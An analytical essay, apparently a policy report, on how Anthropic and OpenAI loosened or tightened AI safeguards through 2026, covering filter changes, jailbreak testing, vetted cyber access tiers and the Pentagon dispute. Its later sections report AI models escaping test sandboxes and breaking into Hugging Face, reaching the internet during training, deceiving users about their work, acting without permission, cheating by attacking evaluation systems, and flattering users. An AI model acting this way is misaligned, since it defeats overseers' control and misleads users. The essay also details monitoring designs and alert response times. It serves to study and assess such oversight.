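The comparison should also include attempts to get past the filter. Anthropic says the safety margin blocks minor jailbreaks, and its diagram of the August update shows the filter's boundary moving to allow many requests that used to fall within that margin. A new filter might therefore catch as many plainly worded harmful requests as the old one but be easier to fool.

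Anthropic's August post gives none of these catch rates. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm, but "generally" could mean 95% or 80%. Anthropic also used the 85% figure for two different measures. In August it was the drop in all biology fallbacks, and in September it was the drop in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. In the invented example the two drops are almost the same, because nearly all fallbacks are false alarms.

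Anthropic retrained the filters and said it had checked them, so the change was more likely a correction than a simple trade of safety for convenience. Anthropic also had a strong reason to be careful, because it had just lost 19 days of sales over one bypass. But outsiders can't verify the most important part of its account.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The next change came with the successor model, which Anthropic introduced on September 1 in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic told users of its programming tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. This was partly because the filter was more precise and partly because Anthropic had changed its rules to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them.

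The same announcement also described the reduction as 60% fewer false positives, which is misleading if some of the earlier blocks were deliberate. In its post after the July return, Anthropic said it was willing to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find. It wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities those models would miss, along with other high-risk work, until it had better ways to limit such work to trustworthy users. The September announcement opened vulnerability searches to everyone and mentioned no exception for the harder kind. If there was none, some requests that the filter used to block correctly became false positives only because Anthropic had changed the definition.

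The timing is also awkward, because in the Amazon report that led to its suspension, Fable 5 had mostly been finding vulnerabilities, and less than three months later Anthropic permitted that use. Anthropic hadn't changed its mind, since it had argued from the start that this was routine defensive work. One could therefore see the September change as correcting an excessive restriction that the government had forced on the company. One could also see it as Anthropic waiting until the pressure had eased. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the government had agreed to the change.

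The risk of keeping the September permission depends heavily on whether the model finds flaws that other models can't. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic attributes to an unnamed security firm: one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other leading model the firm tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, so if it kept the permission, attackers could search for such bugs too. Anthropic would reply that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw. That view is common among security specialists, but it holds best when defenders look first.

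Under Anthropic's July rules, whether the filter should block a search depended on what other widely available models could do. As competitors' models improve, the rules allow more searches, even though Anthropic's own model is no less able to help an attacker. This is defensible, since blocking help that people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' looser filters as grounds for loosening its own.

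In September, Anthropic made a further concession to business customers. At launch, it had required 30-day storage of all Fable 5 traffic, even from businesses, so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It then developed a system that would keep the data under the customer's control, to be introduced in phases from the autumn. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. The filters still ran on their requests, but Anthropic had waived the storage requirement before its replacement was ready. This is a clearer case of loosening than any of the changes to the filters, though it affected only some customers. In the same release, Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation by blocking a known method for newly created developer accounts.

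The company was under considerable commercial pressure by then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly for this reason. They may not be typical, since they are the people most likely to switch between models. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservative and would improve the safeguards over time. This suggests that the complaints affected the pace of the changes more than their direction.

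Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security reports that in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. Combined with the earlier cuts, these would leave biology blocks at roughly 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6) and cybersecurity blocks at roughly 16% of their level before September (0.4 × 0.4). The true figures could be rather different, because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products.

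The cybersecurity figure appears to be measured from the stricter July filter. Anthropic never published how many extra requests that filter blocked, so the figure doesn't show how the September filter compares with the June one. If the number of blocks had risen from 100 in June to 150 in July, the September cut would have brought it down to 60. If it had risen to 250, the same cut would only have returned it to the June level.

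Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and attempts to break into systems or write exploits. In biology, it remains much stricter than the Claude models that preceded Fable 5. The launch filter was so broad that Anthropic could remove most of the blocks and still be more cautious than it had been a year earlier. A company that starts with an extreme filter can present almost any later change as a correction, so it is more useful to judge a filter against the harm it is supposed to prevent than against the filter at launch.

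### Testing the same filter twice

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after one change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the June and July versions "extraordinarily strong". This is the right kind of comparison, but Anthropic gave no catch rates or attack times. News coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also relied on Anthropic for the verdict. The change also tightened the safeguards, and tests are needed more for changes that loosen them.

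The UK institute's results from June are more specific, but using them as a baseline for later versions requires care. The institute warned that it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of task in a short testing window, so the hours it needed don't measure how strong the filter was. The same team might be faster on a second attempt just because it had learned how to do the task.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. On the scale Anthropic had drafted in July, which runs from 0 to 4, only level 4 is critical, so the result doesn't rule out jailbreaks at level 3, which is called high. The scale also measures a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that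 led a model to discover a famous 2021 software flaw would have been serious at the time but would score zero today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. This method is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first but less suitable for tracking a filter over time, because the scores can fall while the filter stays the same or gets worse.

A fixed test avoids this problem. SecureBio gave the same DNA-screening requests to successive versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and could measure exactly how the refusal rate changed, although it did so before release. Anthropic already has a suitable test for cybersecurity. It ran the same automated attacker on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and published the results side by side. It could run that attacker against the filters of June, July, September and November. If the share of tasks the attacker completed stayed near 5% while false positives fell,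 that would be good evidence that the filters had become more accurate. Anthropic would have to update the attacker as new jailbreaks appeared and run each updated attacker against the old filters as well as the new ones. It would also have to count separately the tasks it has since decided to allow, such as searching for vulnerabilities, or a rule change would look like a filter failure.

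## Who gets access, and the pressure to widen it

Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5 to vetted users with fewer filters, under the name Claude Mythos. A developer can loosen this kind of access rule by vetting applicants less carefully or by letting approved users do more. But a growing list of users doesn't by itself prove that a control has weakened, because the developer may have planned all along to admit more people.

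### What a head start can achieve

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a few vetted partners, then to a wider group, and finally to the public with filters. The case for this is strong in cybersecurity, because defenders who get the model first may be able to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can exploit them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted this argument. By then, Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

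A sceptic could reply that such a restriction is only a short delay. The model is just as dangerous when the public gets it, so the delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the partners find 1,000 serious flaws a week but can fix only 400. After nine weeks they have fixed 3,600 and have 5,400 left, which would take about 14 more weeks to fix even if they found no new ones. A developer that ends the restriction at nine weeks leaves most of the flaws open to attackers with an equally good model. But waiting longer achieves little if a rival is about to release a similar model anyway.

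The backlog is a real problem. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how models can now find so many flaws that checking, disclosing and patching them has become the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

### Mythos, from 50 organisations to individual subscribers

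Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

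On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. It wanted more members from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect over 100 million people. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new users.

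The expansion came one day after Anthropic announced plans to list its shares (9to5Mac, 2026). The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since Anthropic had been consulting its partners and the US government about the expansion for several weeks.

In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would require "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Its decision to release Fable 5 to the public a week later is therefore harder to explain. The filters must have been almost finished by June 2, so perhaps Anthropic meant that it had no safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, a combination it called a major challenge. If so, by launching with strict but crude filters, it kept its requirement that safeguards be strong enough to protect other people but dropped its requirement that they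 spare users from false positives.

Defenders kept some of their advantage after June 9 because Fable 5's filter blocked searches for vulnerabilities until Anthropic permitted them on September 1. This extended their head start in finding flaws from nine weeks to about 21, except against anyone who could get past the filter.

Anthropic also widened access to Mythos itself. On August 21 it let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their code, and announced that security companies would build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer who receives only a patch or an alert can't steer the model towards an attack. However, the scans return a list of vulnerabilities, which would help an attacker who submitted somebody else's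 code. Anthropic says the tool is for code the customer owns, but the announcement doesn't describe any way of checking this.

In October Anthropic opened the next version, Mythos 5.1, to members of its Cyber Verification Program. An individual researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply for access. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos.

### Lifting filters for verified users

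Anthropic and OpenAI both run cybersecurity programmes in which they check who a user is and then block fewer of that user's requests. These programmes exist because a filter can't distinguish someone who wants to attack their own server from someone who wants to attack another person's.

| Level | Who can apply | What the developer permits | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification; account security |
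| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on their own systems; writing exploits | Evidence of past security work; background checks; control of devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters | Identity verification; monitoring; a signed statement of permitted use |
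| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The same, for more advanced work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | The same |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) bans activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level. Members normally have to let Anthropic store their data so it can look for misuse, although customers who are already exempt may stay exempt. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so the full biology filter still applies to verified users.

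OpenAI offered wider access from the start. A week after Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organisations, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's models at the time were different from Mythos, so this doesn't show that it was less careful with an equally dangerous model. In May it described three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Verified users at the middle level met fewer refusals, but according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), filters still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

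On August 10 OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak levels and GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often different models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
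| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol's own training led it to refuse nearly all of them. Blue users gain mainly on less risky work, which this test doesn't cover. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past the refusals. OpenAI presents the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% as a response to security researchers' complaints about those refusals.

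OpenAI and Anthropic both gave members access before some of the checks were in place. OpenAI didn't require individual members to use hardware security keys until September 1, three weeks after the launch, and promised improved monitoring in the following weeks and a system card later. Anthropic gave its Defense Access members until December 15 to adopt phishing-resistant logins. Stealing an account is an obvious way for an attacker to reach an unfiltered model, so these controls would have been most useful from the first day.

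Vetting can also be superficial. In Anthropic's programme, organisations attest to their own security measures, though the higher levels also require outside evidence such as accreditation. Graham Helton, a security researcher who went through an earlier version of the process, writes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that it "wasn't exactly robust" and that he could afterwards get Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. In July, Anthropic listed ransomware development among the uses that verification does not unlock. Helton's is only one account, and it predates the October tiers. But Anthropic has since made its review faster as well as more detailed. In October it aimed to answer applicants within seven business days, and it now aims for two days at the lowest level.

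### The Pentagon's demand

An access rule can also limit what an approved customer does. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the negotiations that later failed. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention.

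In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists the department's threats if Anthropic kept these limits. The department would remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. On February 26, Amodei refused to drop them, two days after Anthropic gave up its unrelated commitment to pause development.

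"Lawful" was not enough for him on surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance would allow this. His position on autonomous weapons was less absolute. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

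OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes". The contract forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and enforces them better, because it runs the models on its own cloud service, keeps its own filters and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Keeping the models in the cloud is a real technical barrier, though it may not stop a weapon that stays connected.

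The contract's first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance misleading at best. Users also reacted, pushing Claude above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. On March 2 OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, the example Amodei had given. Public criticism probably helped tighten the contract within days of its signing.

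Other developers accepted the department's general terms. By May 1, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreements to supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department got most of what it wanted without Anthropic, although OpenAI kept some limits. The Next Web's conclusion that the Pentagon will replace any company that limits military use with one that doesn't is therefore too strong.

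Anthropic received the designation on March 4 and challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a California judge struck down one designation, finding that it violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under this ruling, a supplier's restrictions can count as a supply chain risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent.

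In the earlier filter example, a penalty for loosening made a developer's promise believable, but here the government penalized a refusal to loosen. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. As quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

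The designation was still in force in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to grant the rehearing Anthropic requested on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are much broader than the two Amodei named, so the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused to allow.

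### Which pressures changed the rules

The Pentagon made the most explicit threats and got no change from Anthropic, whereas complaints from security professionals led both companies to let verified users do more. This is probably partly because the professionals were asking for something the companies already wanted to sell. They also had a good case. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and each refusal slows a defender down relative to an attacker who uses another tool.

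Scientists are asking for similar access in biology but have so far received less. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes OpenAI's plan to give vetted organisations versions of its models with fewer safeguards for biology and chemistry as well. A vetting mistake could be worse in biology, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching software.

Commercial pressure is harder to isolate because it usually pushes developers in the same direction as users' complaints. Anthropic's finances also partly explain its resistance to the Pentagon. By November investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the size of the disputed contract. The designation threatened more than the contract, since it also affects military contractors that use Claude, but Anthropic could still afford to refuse. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have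 had to agree.

The US government pressed AI companies both to loosen restrictions and to tighten them. Four months after demanding fewer limits on its own use of Claude, it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a bypass of their filters. Later in June it asked OpenAI to restrict early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports. Cyber Security News adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would approve access customer by customer. These demands are consistent if the government wanted to control access to the models, including its own, rather than to make them safer or less safe in general.

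### When wider access is a loosening

Wider access is a planned stage if the developer set conditions beforehand for admitting more people and those conditions have been met. The June expansion of Glasswing comes close to this. Anthropic had called the programme "early access" and a "head start" from the beginning, which implied that others would follow, and each new member had to meet its security requirements. The risk still grew with the membership. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200.

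Opening Mythos to individuals is a less certain case of loosening. Anthropic announced in August that such access would follow, but named no test that its vetting or filters had to pass first. Individuals get a more restricted version than Glasswing's members, who moved to the highest tier. The restrictions may make up for the lighter vetting if the lowest tier still blocks enough dangerous work. Anthropic's rules for the programme list forbidden uses but don't give the share that its controls catch.

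OpenAI deliberately loosened a control with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Among people with the most permissive access, the share of advanced requests that the model declined fell from about 43% to 5%. Those refusals had wrongly blocked honest defenders, but they were also one of the last obstacles to an impostor who had passed the identity check. Whether the decision was a good one therefore depends on OpenAI's vetting and monitoring, part of which it had yet to introduce.

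The Pentagon was asking for a loosening too, since it wanted Anthropic to allow the uses its two limits were meant to prevent. Lifting the limit on weapons could one day be a planned stage, because Amodei objected that the models weren't reliable enough yet. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but by his account it had not accepted.

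## Cases in which controls were tightened

Developers under pressure sometimes tighten their controls. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training, cancelled the release of a new model and began monitoring previously unmonitored work.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | OpenAI's response | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test broke into Hugging Face | Two-week pause in some training; stricter isolation; more monitoring | Monitoring extended again by November |
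| August 7 | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra released on September 3 |
| September 16 | Press reports of undisclosed incidents | Rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models | Incident of September 20 disclosed in five days |
| September 20 | A model in training reached the internet | Second pause, for the most capable models | Pause ended after 11 days |
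| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests | Cancelled the release | GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the model that escaped its test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models that employees were using and on its most advanced training runs, where it thought the risk was highest.

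OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites later tests suggesting that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had therefore controlled its customers' use of its models more strictly than its own testing. It had applied a control too narrowly rather than loosened one, and much of the tightening that followed brought its internal controls closer to those on its public products. In February the company had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the framework's safeguards against misalignment. By August it required monitoring for misalignment whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

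OpenAI quickly stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could resume. The permanent controls took longer to build. Over the following weeks, engineers put stronger barriers around code written by models and rearranged the network so that one breach shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

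Under the new monitoring, small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Constantin calls that a fifth of the machine, which slightly overstates it. If the models use 100 units, the monitors use another 20, which is a sixth of the 120 total, and OpenAI also has plenty of computing that it doesn't monitor this way. The monitoring uses this computing power for as long as it runs, so OpenAI will always have a reason to cut back.

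OpenAI had responded similarly to a milder problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how a model built for long tasks behaved badly during limited use by employees, in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught. The company withdrew access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then let some employees use the model again.

### A threshold that slowed a model down

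On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

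OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the company's new security requirements, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

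This is the best evidence that a written threshold can restrain a company. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI acted before it was certain of the rating. Its leaders could have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the framework's clause about rivals might have let them avoid the restrictions, but OpenAI's posts on Astra from August and early September don't mention using that clause. However, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, so nobody can tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the incident.

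The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. At launch, OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI published some evidence for that decision. On a set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

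The second result is impressive but narrow, because OpenAI had modelled the test on the kind of misbehaviour it had most reason to train away. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a different test and found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of attack without becoming more cautious about others.

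Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would also limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a handful of partners, and linked the new launch strategy to the July incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI expected these outward-facing controls to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It planned to adjust them to reduce interruptions and to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic had taken the same approach with Fable 5. By November 5, OpenAI had announced another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to *Safety*, its list of safety news.

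### Disclosure and the second escape

The Hugging Face incident led journalists and outside researchers to look for similar incidents. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company had admitted to some incidents only after others made them public.

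On September 16, OpenAI published rules for investigating and disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six reports on cases such as models hiding mistakes from users. The company said the reports didn't cover every case it knew about, so outsiders can't use them to work out how often its models misbehave. They are still an improvement on disclosing cases only when a journalist asks.

The new rules were soon tested. On September 20, a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

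The escape happened about a month after OpenAI had described its stronger network controls, so those controls weren't yet adequate. The new monitoring system did better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the problem within 15 minutes and that somebody started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had also replayed the records of the July incident through the system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the models had broken into Hugging Face. The September alert is stronger evidence than the replay, because the system's designers already knew what had happened in July.

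But Mint reports that staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, they should have paused it if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Perhaps they didn't class this alert as serious enough, or they decided quickly but had trouble shutting the run down. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order but doesn't help staff decide sooner to give one.

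### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra (called Astra 6.1 in some reports) in October. It was a different model from the one that escaped on September 20. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

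The model was also less lazy than its predecessor. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. Customers want persistence, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value when it chose not to release the model rather than accept the side effects.

How much OpenAI gave up by withholding the model is debatable. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Even without a safety framework, a company would have reason to withhold a product that deceives customers about the work it has done. But the timing was inconvenient. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had the better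 model at the time. He welcomed the decision and thought OpenAI could easily skip a version, less than a month after the last one.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. OpenAI had planned the cancelled release for October, so customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI held back one model, not the whole generation, and released others in the 6.1 series, including GPT-6.1 Sol. On November 18, OpenAI presented the decision as an example of pacing releases to meet its safety standards and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases down.

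### The unfinished framework

OpenAI promised on August 18 to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to cover these safeguards in both training and deployment. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Constantin, and the company thought it no longer fitted the models it was building.

OpenAI then issued guidelines on September 29 for making a safety case before training a frontier model. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the main requirements are that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep them in well-tested sandboxes, store records of their actions where nobody can alter them, and monitor them with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by employees or customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still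 working on a framework to codify the practices.

The guidelines also ask staff to record their objections beforehand, and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi called them a good list but wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted breach as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help guard against the kind of complacency that preceded the Challenger disaster.

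By November 18, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and was using its strongest models to look for ways to escape its own sandboxes. But there is no sign that it had published the rewritten framework. The safety news it listed between October 7 and November 9 doesn't include it, and the GPT-6.2 system card still uses the High and Critical levels.

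OpenAI's practice therefore became stricter before its rules did, which makes the new controls easier to withdraw. If OpenAI reduced its monitoring next year, critics could cite a blog post but probably not a broken commitment in the framework. The November account is also vague about who checks OpenAI's judgment that a model is safe enough to move to the next stage. It states that such decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

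So far, the controls on OpenAI's own research have lasted longer than the pauses, which were meant to be temporary. In October the company was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and by November it had extended monitoring to every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. One reason may be that these controls protect OpenAI from the consequences of its own accidents, and no customer complains about them. OpenAI could still loosen them because of the burden they impose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained in December that pausing had hurt it competitively and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic said it decided to delay training for six weeks independently of any safety incidents, so the delay may not have been a response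 to OpenAI's pauses.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

Controls on consumer products have been both tightened and loosened. OpenAI itself reported one case of loosening in May 2025. On April 25, the company had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery, and the model began to validate people's doubts and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trials with users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

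Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint alleges that the company relaxed its rules on suicide twice in the year before his death, first by telling the model to continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing, and later by removing suicide from the subjects it had to refuse outright. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The first change could have been well meant, since a model that ends the conversation may leave a desperate person more alone. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI changed its rules for that reason or to keep people using the product, and whether the changes contributed to the death.

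On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls 34 days later, on September 29, 2025. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up their release, though OpenAI may already have been planning them.

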